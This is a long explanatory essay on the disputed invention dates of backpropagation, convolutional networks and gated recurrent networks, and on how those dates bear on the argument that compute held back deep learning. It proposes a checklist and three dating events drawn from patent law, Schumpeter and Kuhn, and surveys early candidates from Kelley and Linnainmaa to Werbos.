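# Dating the invention of backpropagation, convolutional networks and gated recurrence

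## The three methods and why their dates matter

Backpropagation, convolutional networks and gated recurrent networks are three methods for building and training neural networks, the kind of program behind most present-day image recognition. Backpropagation is a way to work out how to correct a network's mistakes. Convolutional networks are a network design meant mainly for images, and gated recurrent networks are one for sequences such as speech or text. All three methods are decades old, and their dates of invention are disputed because several people described each one, sometimes without knowing of each other's work, before it was widely used. The dispute is partly about credit, but the dates also matter to an argument about what holds research back. If a method went unused until computers were powerful enough, the field may have lacked computing power rather than ideas.

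### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has one weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed curve to the total, often one that converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and passes the result to other units. Without the curve, any number of units in a row would amount to a single weighted sum. The units are arranged in layers. The bottom layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the top layer gives the answer, such as a score for "cat". The hidden layers are in between, and nobody specifies what their units should represent.

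Training starts from small random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function combines the network's errors on those examples into one number. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is a unit's actual output, d is its correct output, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, with ε a small number such as 0.1, then recalculates the slopes and repeats. In one of the 1986 experiments, a network with two hidden units took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows of six binary digits to learn to tell whether a row was symmetrical about its middle.

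### What each method does

The hard part is finding the slopes for the hidden layers. One could nudge each weight in turn, rerun the whole network and measure the change in the loss, but that takes one run per weight at every step. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, call this the main obstacle to the approach, since the weights can number in the millions or billions. Backpropagation gets every slope from two passes. The forward pass runs an example through the network and stores each unit's output. The backward pass carries the error down from the top, layer by layer. The lecture notes in the University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning* describe this as each layer blaming the one below for some of the error. A unit's share depends on the shares of the units it feeds and on the weights connecting it to them.

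A chain of two weights, without the squeezing curve, shows the arithmetic. If the input is 1, the first weight 0.5 and the second weight 2, the output is 1. If the output should have been 0, the blame there is 1. The slope for the second weight is that blame times the number the connection carried, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The blame at the hidden unit is the output's blame times the second weight, 1 × 2 = 2, so the slope for the first weight is 2 × 1 = 2. Subtracting a tenth of its slope from each weight changes the weights to 0.3 and 1.95, and the output falls from 1 to 0.585.

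The same bookkeeping works for any calculation that consists of simple differentiable operations. Mathematicians call it the reverse mode of differentiation, and it computes all the derivatives of one output in a single backward pass. Backpropagation is the reverse mode applied to training a neural network. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that the method is so useful because computing the whole gradient takes at most a small fixed multiple of the work of the original calculation, however many variables there are. That multiple is three if one allows only polynomial operations and counts only multiplications. The simplest version needs more memory, since it has to store every intermediate value until the backward pass reaches it.

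A convolutional network reuses a small set of weights all over an image. The weights form a small grid called a filter, which might respond to a slanting edge. The network slides the filter across the image a few pixels at a time and records its response at each position. This operation is called convolution, and using the same weights at every position is called weight sharing. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 conference paper, describes the network now called AlexNet. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. A single unit connected to every number in the input would need 150,528. Weight sharing reduces the number of weights, but the network still needs a lot of computation. The first layer applies its filters at 55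 × 55 positions, which takes about 105 million multiplications per image. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, convolutional networks had until then required too much computation to apply on a large scale to high-resolution images.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds the result of each step into the next, which gives it some memory of what came earlier. Rumelhart and colleagues explained how to train one with backpropagation by treating each time step as another layer with the same weights. Long sequences are a problem because the error signal is multiplied at every step on its way back. If each multiplication halves the signal, after a hundred steps it has shrunk to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size.

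A gated recurrent network adds a memory cell controlled by gates, which are learned multipliers, usually between 0 and 1. One gate controls how much of the old content stays in the cell, another how much new material enters, and a third how much flows out to the rest of the network. In the form now common, the new content of the cell equals (keep gate × old content) + (input gate × new material). With the keep gate at 0.99, more than a third of the original content remains after a hundred steps, and so does more than a third of an error signal passed back along the cell during training. The best-known design of this kind is long short-term memory, or LSTM.

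### From a long lag to a shortage of compute

The dates matter because of an argument about compute, the field's word for the arithmetic that a calculation takes, or that a machine or a budget can supply. The argument is that the idea existed by year X but succeeded only in year Y, and computers became far cheaper in between, so compute was the constraint.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay on how the available machines favour some research ideas over others, Hooker (2020) writes that most of the components of deep networks had been in place for decades, and that the gap before they succeeded "is in large part due to incompatible hardware". She attributes the delay to the kind of machine as much as to the amount of arithmetic it could do. Ordinary processors fetch instructions and data through one narrow channel to memory, so they are poorly suited to the huge batches of multiplications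 that a network needs. Graphics processors (GPUs), built for video games, do such multiplications in parallel. She gives the example of a Google team that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that classified cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

The argument appeals partly because it overturns an older verdict. In his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of both the 1986 paper and the AlexNet paper, says that most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, believing that it could not make good use of many layers. He also describes a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of a rival method. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks worked so well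 on large data sets, and Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both predictions were wrong. Hinton thinks the obstacle had been practical, with computers thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small.

That is an interested party's recollection, and it names two shortages. (Hinton adds a third problem, initial weights so small that the error signal died out on its way down through the layers.) The AlexNet paper, which he co-wrote, also calls for both more data and more computation, so it hardly counts as independent support. Its training images came from ImageNet, first released in 2009, and *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, published by Understanding AI, says AlexNet would have failed without it. Data, software and know-how all changed between X and Y, along with the price of computing. Cheaper computers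 therefore don't by themselves show that compute was the constraint. That claim needs a separate test, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Testing that step requires a value for X, and backpropagation alone has several defensible dates, each for a different event. Y here is 2012, the year AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, set out the reverse mode in a master's thesis on rounding errors, which gives a lag of 42 years. He was not thinking of neural networks, and Griewank reports that he published some of the results in English only in 1976. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's account for Serious Science, Paul Werbos was the first to apply the method to neural networks, in 1982, which gives a lag of 30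 years. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) has 1981 instead. The paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams that made the method popular appeared in *Nature* in October 1986, 26 years before AlexNet's win.

A 16-year difference in a method's date greatly changes the estimate of how much compute it lacked. As a rough assumption, suppose that the computing power one can buy doubles every two years, the pace Gordon Moore predicted for the number of transistors on a chip. Over 42 years that is 21 doublings, a factor of about two million. Over 30 years the factor is about 33,000, and over 26 years about 8,000. Someone who dates the method to 1970 will therefore think it arrived with millions of times too little compute, while someone who dates it to 1986 will think the shortfall was in the thousands. Estimates from memory vary just as much. Computers are "thousands of times too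 slow" in Hinton's lecture, but the figure is "millions" in a list of his lessons on University of Waterloo slides.

The choice of X also changes which shortage of compute matters. By Schmidhuber's figures for Serious Science, a dollar bought 10,000 times as much computing speed between 1980 and 1990 as in the decade when people were first developing backpropagation, which made the first experiments possible on fairly cheap desktop machines. His claim is about having enough compute to try the method, which is far less than winning a contest with it required. Training compute is the arithmetic needed to train one model to the payoff result, the large-scale success that fixes Y. For AlexNet, this took five to six days on two graphics cards. Experiment compute is the arithmetic used in all the trial runs for finding a method, tuning it and showing that it works. Krizhevsky and colleagues were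 referring to this when they wrote that slower-learning units would have kept them from experimenting with networks of AlexNet's size.

Even careful writers get the dates wrong. Hooker writes that backpropagation was invented in 1963, reinvented in 1976 and reinvented again in 1988. Her second date is that of Linnainmaa's English paper, published six years after his thesis. She credits the third reinvention date to Rumelhart and his co-authors, whose paper in *Nature* had appeared two years earlier. The lag to 2012 is 49, 36 or 24 years, depending on which of her dates is used.

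To support the argument, a date needs a defined method, so that people who disagree are dating the same thing. It also needs a named event, such as the first written description or the first successful run, a document in which others can check that the event took place, and a stated uncertainty. For the 1970 date, the method would be the reverse mode of differentiation, not yet backpropagation. The event would be its first written description, and the document would be Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis. The uncertainty would be about five years, since Griewank also credits a researcher named Ostrowski with discovering and using the reverse mode that much earlier, in models of chemical processes.

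## Deciding what was invented and which event to date

Two people can agree about every document and still disagree about who was first, because they mean different things by the same name. Michael Williams, a former chief curator of the Computer History Museum, liked to point out that anything can be a first if you put enough adjectives before the noun, according to the museum's *Programming the ENIAC*. Settling the definition and the event to date before looking at any candidate avoids this problem.

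### Writing the checklist first

Suppose we define a method by a list of features and date it to the year of the earliest known document that has all of them. Adding a feature can only disqualify documents, so the date stays the same or becomes later, while removing one can only keep the date the same or make it earlier. Someone who favours a particular candidate can therefore make it the earliest by changing the list.

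*EDSAC text is corrected; thoughts on email "firsts"*, a post to a mailing list for historians of computing, describes a man who claimed to have invented e-mail. He worked hard to date his system as early as possible, and he argued that everything before 1980 was mere "messaging", which narrowed the meaning of "mail" enough to exclude his rivals.

The dispute over the first computer shows how a checklist helps. The museum asks whether the machine has to be electronic, keep its program in memory, be general-purpose, and actually exist. ENIAC, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania finished in 1945, was electronic, general-purpose and real, but its operators at first set up each problem with cables and switches. John von Neumann and his collaborators described a stored-program design the same year, but it then existed only on paper. Moyer, in *Who built the first computer?*, asks whether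 von Neumann deserves more of the credit. Each candidate has three of the four features but lacks a different one, so counting features doesn't decide between them. The museum's *The Neverending Quest for “Firsts”* adds that the historian Thomas Haigh and his collaborators now credit ENIAC, after later modifications, as the first computer to run a program stored in memory.

To build a checklist for a method, one starts from a standard modern description and removes one feature at a time. If specialists would still use the name, the feature is merely usual. If they would not, it belongs on the list. How well the method performed and what its author called it do not belong there. For backpropagation this gives five statements, each of which a reader can mark true or false with a document in hand:

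1. The network has adjustable weights and at least one hidden layer.
2. A loss function measures the error in its output.
3. The slopes of the loss come from differentiation, without trial changes to the weights.
4. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights, hidden layers included.
5. Training uses those slopes to change the weights.

To check this list, the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams should pass, and it does. Changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network should fail, and it fails items 3 and 4. Without the parts about networks and training, the list describes the reverse mode of automatic differentiation in general, and the date could be 1970 or earlier.

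Suppose a document satisfies the first four statements but uses the slopes only to study how sensitive the output is to each weight. Its entry should read "4/5, lacks 5", and it does not set the date of the invention. The name of the missing feature matters more than the fraction, because the fraction depends on how the statements are divided. If 3 and 4 were merged, the same document would score three out of four.

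United States patent law is just as strict. For applications filed before 16 March 2013, the first person to invent something had the better claim to the patent, so examiners and judges had to date inventions too. The US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners sets out their rules in *Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024). When two parties contest an invention, the agreed definition is called the "count". A party has to prove every element of it, and a near equivalent isn't enough. A party who thinks the count is badly drawn can ask to amend it. The same rule suits the history of a method. If a feature on the list turns out to be a mistake, the historian changes the list openly and scores every candidate again.

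Old documents often leave out things their readers already knew. Patent law has a workable rule for this too, which counts a missing element as present only if the text necessarily implies it and a skilled reader at the time would have understood that. A 1970 thesis is therefore judged by what a specialist in 1970 would have understood from it.

### Three events to date

The **first appearance** is the earliest document that states every defining feature of the method, whatever its purpose, language or readership. A document qualifies if each item on the checklist can be matched to a page number. Anyone who can read the document can repeat this test without judging how well the method worked. Writing a method down doesn't require a computer, so a shortage of compute is less likely to have delayed this date than the other two.

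Its weakness is that it gives credit for documents nobody read. It also invites hindsight, since a modern reader who knows where some equations led will easily find a method in them that their author never saw. Patent courts have faced the same problem. In *Langer v. Kaufman*, a case in the USPTO manual, nobody recognised a new form of a catalyst when it was first produced, and the court would not allow later recognition to backdate the invention. The equivalent here is to require the author to state what the procedure computes. Even then, the date is only that of the earliest known document. Historians believed for centuries that machines like Blaise Pascal's were the first mechanical calculators, until new discoveries changed that view.

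The **working demonstration** is the earliest documented run in which the method learned a task it was meant for. A run qualifies if it used every feature on the checklist, the network did better after training than before, and a report identifies the task, the data and the result. Using this date excludes plausible proposals that would have failed.

It is hard to decide what counts as a real task. In the 1986 symmetry experiment, the network trained on every possible row, so no unseen row was left to test it on. Some readers will call that a demonstration of learning and others a toy. Patent law requires that the invention worked for its intended purpose, but not that it was ready to sell. A laboratory test may be enough if the inventor can show how its conditions relate to real use. Taking the purpose from the document itself seems the best rule here as well, although it favours modest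 authors, who can pass by claiming only to solve a toy problem. The record should therefore give the task and its size, so that a stricter reader can pick a later run.

Dating an invention from its demonstration also creates a problem for the argument about compute, because the demonstration itself requires a computer. If researchers had the idea but waited ten years for a machine that could test it, a lag counted from the demonstration leaves out those ten years.

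The **usable recipe** is the earliest public description, with its settings and tools, from which a competent outsider could get good results on a problem of practical size. The best evidence is a report of success from somebody who had no tie to the original group and worked from the published description. Without such a report, one can check whether the description gives the number and size of the layers, the range of the initial weights, the step size, how to prepare the data and when to stop training. Such details can determine whether a method works at all, as Hinton's remark about initial weights that were too small suggests.

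The nearest legal idea is enablement, the rule that a patent application must teach a skilled reader how to make and use the invention. A related test in the manual is whether such a reader could get it working without "extensive experimentation". That is a good threshold for a recipe too, so a description was incomplete if the outsider needed a research project to find the settings.

People who know what happened later tend to date the recipe too close to the payoff, because "good results" and "practical size" can be interpreted loosely. If a problem of practical size means sorting more than a million photographs into a thousand categories, both the recipe for convolutional networks and the payoff date from AlexNet in 2012. The lag is then zero by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what researchers lacked before. The standard has to come from the year of the description, for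 instance by asking whether anybody at the time was paying to have a problem of that size solved. "Tools" must be interpreted with the same care. If the recipe works only on a machine that few people could afford, the date already reflects the price of computing, and the record should name the machine.

### What patent law adds

Patent lawyers split invention into conception and reduction to practice. Conception occurs when the inventor forms a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", and other evidence has to corroborate it. Actual reduction to practice means building the thing or performing the process and showing that it works. Filing a patent application also counts, as "constructive" reduction to practice. In these terms, a first appearance on paper is roughly conception, and a working demonstration is roughly actual reduction to practice.

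An inventor can conceive of something without knowing that it will work, but it is hard to distinguish an unproven idea from a mere wish. The courts have spent years on this problem in the dispute over CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool. The contested patent claims cover its use with a single guide RNA in eukaryotic cells, the kind that plants and animals have. According to Anderson, Sahlsten and McLaughlan, of the law firm Finnegan, the University of California and its partners claimed conception on 1 March 2012 and reduction to practice on 9 August. The date for their rival, the Broad Institute, was 5 October. The patent board decided for Broad, citing the California scientists' doubts about whether their experiments would carry over to human cells. In May 2025 an appeals court ruled that the board had applied the wrong standard for conception.

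Sherkow (2025), in *A “Bare Hope of A Result”*, criticised the court's decision as self-contradictory and in tension with the doctrine that separates a definite idea from a bare hope. When the case came back, Katz (2026), in the board's *Judgment*, again found no California conception earlier than Broad's reduction to practice. Knobbe Martens, in *One Battle After Another Broad Institute Wins at PTAB in CRISPR Dispute*, attributes this finding to the substantive changes the scientists were still making to their system. The claimed dates are seven months apart and were still disputed fourteen years later. A historian can use the distinction between a definite idea and a bare hope without dating events so precisely. By that standard, a paper that sets out every feature counts as a first appearance, even if its author had doubts and never ran anything. Hoping that networks with hidden layers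 might somehow learn is not enough.

Patent law is a poor guide in other respects, because its purpose is to award a right. Someone who conceived first but finished second could still win by showing steady work from just before the rival's conception. Someone who finished first but then hid the invention could be treated as the later inventor and lose. Filing an application counted as a reduction to practice but publishing an article did not, a rule poorly suited to a field that announces its methods in articles. Until the rules changed in the 1990s, inventors generally could not use work done abroad to establish a date of invention, so Linnainmaa's work in Helsinki in 1970 would not have given him one. For newer applications, priority depends on the filing date rather than on who invented first.

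### Invention and innovation

In *The Theory of Economic Development*, the English version of a book from 1911, the economist Joseph Schumpeter (1934) separated invention from innovation, the work of putting something new into economic practice. He wrote that inventions are "economically irrelevant" until somebody does that work, which takes quite different aptitudes from inventing. He thought that many new possibilities are always available, and that writers are often already discussing them.

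Schumpeter gave three reasons why so few people act on new ideas. First, anyone who leaves the routine lacks the data that normally guide decisions. Second, habits of thought pull people back towards what they know, and he noted that scientists find it just as hard to adopt a new method. Third, other people resist the change. On his account, a long gap between an idea and its use is ordinary even without a shortage of equipment, so anyone who attributes the gap to a lack of compute has to show that habit and resistance were not enough to cause it.

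Schumpeter's distinction between invention and innovation helps keep the invention date and the payoff date apart, but it doesn't fit research methods closely. His innovator is an entrepreneur who has to persuade a banker, whereas AlexNet's payoff was a contest win with no product for sale. His scheme also has only two stages, with no place between them for a working demonstration or a usable recipe. *In the Shadow of Schumpeter* (2008) finds that he offered few if any analyses of the process of innovation itself. Maclaurin, the MIT economist who later developed Schumpeter's ideas, admitted that "innovation" lacked a precise definition but still thought its contrast with invention worth stressing.

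### Kuhn's objection to single dates

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn doubted that discoveries have the kind of date people look for. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) asked when oxygen was discovered. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance chemists then used to explain burning. Antoine Lavoisier reported the same year that it was air itself, only purer, and by 1777 he concluded that it was a distinct gas, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Even then he believed that oxygen gas formed only when a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat.

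Kuhn argued that having a sample of oxygen isn't enough to count as discovering it, since everyone who ever bottled air has had some. Requiring a correct theory is too strict, because the mistaken idea of caloric lingered until the 1860s, long after oxygen had become a standard chemical substance. Discovering a new sort of thing means recognising "both that something is and what it is", which takes time. Kuhn therefore placed the discovery between 1774 and about 1777, and considered any single date within that range arbitrary. He likewise said only that X-rays emerged in Würzburg between 8 November and 28 December 1895.

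The lesson for methods is to record a range of dates. Kuhn's two kinds of recognition can also happen at different times here, because someone can write down a backward pass without seeing that it would train a network. But Kuhn wrote that when the concepts are ready in advance, people can recognise that something exists and what it is in the same instant. That exception covers much of the present subject, since the calculus behind backpropagation was centuries old and someone who writes an algorithm usually knows what it computes. An uncertainty of about three years, as with oxygen, would hardly matter in a lag of several decades. The much larger gap between Linnainmaa's thesis and the 1986 paper comes mostly from dating different things.

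Kuhn also left out Carl Scheele, the Swedish apothecary who was the earliest claimant to prepare fairly pure oxygen. Others had repeatedly announced the discovery before Scheele's work came out, so it had no effect on the pattern that interested Kuhn. Leaving out such work makes sense in a history of influence, but it would discard evidence about how much compute a discovery needed, because even an unread document shows that somebody could reach the idea with the means of the time. An unread document is a bad starting point for measuring how long a lack of compute delayed the method, because potential users didn't know about it.

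### The dating record

For this reason, the record should give the date as a range, with a reason for each end, such as the days a journal received and printed a paper. It should also include the document's language and publication status, which show who could have read it. A thesis in Finnish and an article in *Nature* may contain the same equations, but the article reaches far more people.

The best evidence that anyone actually read the document is a later author who cites it and uses what is in it. Reviews, translations and letters from the time are also good evidence, but a claimant's memory decades later is weaker. A lack of citations does not prove that nobody read it, because people borrow without citing. The entry is then "none found", with a note of where the search was made.

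The blank record below covers one candidate and one event, so a paper that both describes a method and reports a run needs two records.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Method | Name, and the checklist in full |
| Candidate | Author, and the document or run |
| Event | First appearance, working demonstration or usable recipe |
| Date range | Earliest and latest date, with the evidence for each |
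| Features | Score, page numbers, and the name of any missing feature |
| Task | Data, size of network and result, if there was a run |
| Computer | Machine and running time, if known |
| Language | Original language, and year of any translation |
| Publication status | Private paper, thesis, technical report, conference paper, article or book |
| Readership | Who cited or used it, and when |
| Source of the date | Document from the time, or later recollection |

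Even wide date ranges can be useful if they do not overlap, because they still show which event came first. Brian (2014), a contributor to the computing historians' mailing list, pointed out that in accident investigations the order of events often helps to rule out a supposed cause. Similarly, if a method was demonstrated working before a certain kind of machine existed, the demonstration can't have depended on that machine, even if the exact year of either is unknown.

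## Dating backpropagation

Backpropagation has about a dozen candidate inventors, most of whom invented at least part of it. Some wrote down the backward pass but had no neural network. Others had a network with hidden units but no way to find the slopes of a loss function. The checklist distinguishes their work by five criteria: hidden units with adjustable weights, a loss function, exact slopes found by differentiation, a single backward pass that computes all the slopes, and training that uses them to change the weights.

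A sixth item could be the ability to handle irregular connections. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams allows connections to skip layers, and the general form of the backward pass works on any calculation that doesn't loop back on itself. Specialists would still speak of backpropagation if every layer fed only the next one, so this generality is usual but not defining. It is still worth noting for each document, because whether the reverse mode dates from the early 1960s or from 1970 depends on whether this generality is required.

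### The backward pass in numbers

Griewank explains the reverse mode with a small example from Linnainmaa's 1976 paper. It has two inputs, u₀ and u₁, and computes u₂ from u₀ and u₁, u₃ from u₁ and u₂, and u₄ from u₂ and u₃. The example leaves the operations open. If u₂ = u₀ × u₁, u₃ = u₁ + u₂ and u₄ = u₂ × u₃, then for u₀ = 2 and u₁ = 3 the forward pass gives u₂ = 6, u₃ = 9 and u₄ = 54.

The backward pass starts from the end and computes how much the final result changes per unit of change in each value. For u₄ itself, this rate is 1. For u₃ it is 6, because u₄ is 6 × u₃. For u₂ it is 15, of which 9 is direct and 6 comes through u₃. For u₁ it is 36, of which 2 × 15 comes through u₂ and 1 × 6 through u₃. For u₀, which acts only through u₂, it is 3 × 15 = 45. As a check, raising u₀ from 2 to 2.01 changes the result to 54.4509, which implies a slope of 45.09. The extra 0.09 comes from the size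 of the increase.

The backward pass saves work by computing the 15 once and using it twice. It takes four multiplications here, whereas tracing every route from the inputs to the result separately takes seven. The difference grows in deeper calculations. With ten fully connected layers of ten units between one input and one output, there are ten billion routes but only 920 connections, and the backward pass processes each connection once.

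This saving explains the small fixed multiple mentioned earlier, which Griewank calls the cheap gradient principle. For a function f with a single output,

work(all slopes of f) ≤ ω × work(f),

where ω does not depend on the number of inputs. The reason is that each elementary step of the forward pass needs one matching step on the way back, and that step costs at most a fixed multiple of the original. Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed ceiling of 6 for the constant and a typical value of 2 to 3. They also timed it on a formula from physical chemistry with 50 variables. The reverse mode took about twice as long as the formula alone, and numerical differences took almost 29 times as long. The principle fails for calculations with many outputs, since the cost grows with their number, but a loss is a single number.

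NETtalk, a program of the mid-1980s that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights. Finite differences would need 18,630 runs of the network for each gradient, one as a baseline and one per weight. If backpropagation takes as much computation as three runs, it is about 6,200 times faster, so an hour's training would otherwise have taken more than eight months. The checklist therefore has to include the single backward pass. Even specialists in optimisation were slow to recognise this difference. Griewank quotes Philip Wolfe, who in 1982 was still correcting the "common misconception" that computing the gradient of a function of n variables takes n + 1 times as much work as computing the function. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5.

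### Flight paths before networks

Engineers had the backward pass before anyone used it on a neural network. Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing a series of settings, such as a rocket's thrust at each moment, so as to minimise a cost such as fuel. The rocket's state at one moment, together with the setting chosen then, determines its state at the next. A layered network has the same structure, with layers in place of moments and weights in place of settings. *Optimal Control Theoretic Neural Optimizer* (2025) sets out the correspondence. If xₖ is the state at stage k, θₖ the setting and fₖ the rule that produces the next state, then the sensitivity λ of the final cost obeys

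λₖ = (∂fₖ/∂xₖ)ᵀ λₖ₊₁, and the slope for θₖ is (∂fₖ/∂θₖ)ᵀ λₖ₊₁.

Control theorists call λ the costate or adjoint. In a network, it is the error signal passed down from the layer above. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) derives backpropagation as "exactly the adjoint equation", using an approach similar to that of a 1988 paper by Yann LeCun. Both derivations came after backpropagation was known, so they prove that the mathematics is the same but not that anyone in 1960 saw the connection.

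According to Schmidhuber's *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 performed steepest descent by applying the chain rule repeatedly from the last stage to the first, and in 1962 Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation so that it needed only the chain rule. Schmidhuber is himself a party to the field's disputes over credit, but he names the document behind each claim, so others can check it. The Chessprogramming wiki lists Dreyfus's work as a 1961 RAND Corporation paper, so the work dates from 1961 or 1962. *Neural ODEs as Feedback Policies for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022) also traces the first derivations to the "Kelley-Bryson gradient method". Baydin and colleagues go back slightly further, to the maximum principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, which contains the essence of the reverse mode for systems that change continuously.

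*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) lists optimal trajectories in flight control and resource allocation among the early uses. So the early papers have an objective to minimise, exact gradients, a backward pass and settings that change in response, but no network or hidden units.

Schmidhuber also points out that the control papers passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it as full matrices, and did not discuss links that skip a stage or the computation saved when most connections are missing. He adds that this may have seemed obvious to the control theorists. It probably was fairly obvious, at least for the skipping links, because one can copy a value unchanged through the stages in between and then apply the standard method. By the patent-law test of what a skilled reader would have understood, the reverse mode for staged systems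 dates from 1960–62, though the general case was not spelled out until 1970.

### Networks without slopes

Neural network researchers of the same years had hidden units but couldn't train them. Most used threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs was high enough and 0 otherwise. The model came from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 had treated nerve cells as all-or-none devices. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged, so the slope is zero, except at the threshold, where the output jumps and has no slope. The chain rule multiplies the error signal by that zero, so none of it reaches the layers below. A smooth S-shaped curve has a usable slope everywhere, equal to y(1 − y) for an output y, or 0.25 when y is 0.5. Flight paths are mostly smooth, which may be one reason control engineers found the method first.

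Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in his 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics*. The correct outputs for hidden units were unknown, so he used rules of thumb to convert the errors at the output into errors for the hidden units. The procedure tended to become unstable unless the first layer learned much more slowly than the second. Despite its name, it shares little with modern backpropagation apart from having hidden units and passing errors backward, because it involves no differentiation. In most of his experiments, Rosenblatt wired the first layer at random and trained only the second.

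In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single layer by gradient descent on the squared error, but they kept the threshold in their two-layer machines and never found a rule that could adjust both layers. In an interview published in 2000, Widrow recalled that they had tried hard, and said that backpropagation would not have worked with their hard-threshold units. The design of the machines supports this explanation, though he gave it in hindsight.

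Shun'ichi Amari is the hardest candidate to assess. In 1967 he published a way to train networks of several layers by stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the weights after each example instead of after a full sweep. Later accounts describe a five-layer network, with two adjustable layers, that learned to separate patterns no single layer can separate. That would cover every item except perhaps the shared backward pass. Schmidhuber lists Amari among those who discussed gradient descent in such systems, and credits the efficient version to others. Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that he was ready to believe Amari had found the method in the late 1960s, but that Amari hadn't done anything with it. The experiment doesn't show whether Amari used a shared pass, because with two adjustable layers a separate formula for each weight takes only modestly more computation. If his derivation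 reused the output errors for all the hidden weights, the first appearance and probably the working demonstration both move to 1967 or 1968.

### Rounding errors, chemical plants and compilers

Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors accumulate over a long calculation. In the example above, suppose the computer stores u₂ as 6.001 instead of 6. The backward pass gave u₂ a factor of 15, so the result should be off by about 0.015. The computer gets 6.001 × 9.001, which is just over 54.015 instead of 54. Doing this for every step gives an estimate of the total error, using the same factors needed to train a network.

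By his own account to Griewank, Linnainmaa thought of the method in 1970, while he was in a park in Copenhagen one sunny afternoon. This is a memory from some four decades later, but the location is plausible because people at Helsinki had to take heavy computing jobs to a centre in Copenhagen that had an IBM 7094. His thesis gives the general method for any graph and, as Schmidhuber notes, includes FORTRAN code. But it has no network, loss or training, so it scores lower on the checklist for backpropagation than Kelley's paper of ten years earlier.

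Linnainmaa did not present his approach as an efficient way to compute gradients. Griewank reports that the approach received little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. Hardly any neural network researchers seem to have used the 1976 English version either.

The chemical modeller Ostrowski (also spelled Ostrovskii) and his colleagues did not publish until 1971. Griewank puts him about five years ahead of Linnainmaa, but earlier private use can't determine the date of a document. Ostrowski's group had already proposed saving memory by keeping only some of the intermediate values and recomputing the rest, which suggests that they had thought about running the method on real machines. Gary Hachtel and colleagues computed gradients in reverse to optimise electronic circuits, in work that Griewank also dates to the 1960s.

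Bert Speelpenning reached the same method from compiler design. His adviser at the University of Illinois wanted efficient code for the derivatives of certain differential equations. Speelpenning's 1980 thesis presented what Baydin and colleagues consider the first truly automatic version, which generated the backward pass from a program in a general-purpose language. Such a tool would have saved neural network researchers from deriving gradients by hand, but researchers in the two fields ignored each other's work. Griewank rediscovered the reverse mode in the summer of 1987, the year after the *Nature* paper, when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

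### Werbos and his committee

Paul Werbos said in a 1993 interview that he worked out backpropagation in about 1971, while he was a doctoral student at Harvard. By 1993 credit for the method was already valuable, and no known document from 1971 supports his account. He said he had been trying to translate Freud's ideas into mathematics. Freud had supposed that if A causes B, an emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the link between them. The backward pass follows the same rule, with blame for the error in place of the charge and a weight in place of the link.

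Werbos recalled that when he first proposed the idea for a course paper, Yu-Chi Ho, a control theorist on his committee, doubted that it would work and wanted theorems first. (Ho and Bryson wrote a 1969 textbook that some people later cited as the origin of backpropagation.) According to Werbos, the committee later agreed that a simplified version would work but rejected it as too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He needed a sponsor and approached Marvin Minsky, then the best-known critic of perceptrons. Werbos recalled Minsky replying that everybody knew a neuron puts out ones and zeros, and that two non-biologists who denied this would not be believed. In his own interview, Minsky also mentioned the slow computers of 1970. Finally, the political scientist Karl Deutsch offered Werbos a forecasting problem about nationalism, and Werbos used the backward pass to fit the model.

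Werbos submitted his thesis, *Beyond Regression*, in 1974. Baydin and colleagues credit it with formalizing the method for discrete variables ordered by dependency. Schmidhuber finds some "preliminary, NN-specific discussion" in section 5.5.1. The forecasting run does not count as a demonstration of backpropagation, because its model was a statistical time-series model with no hidden layer.

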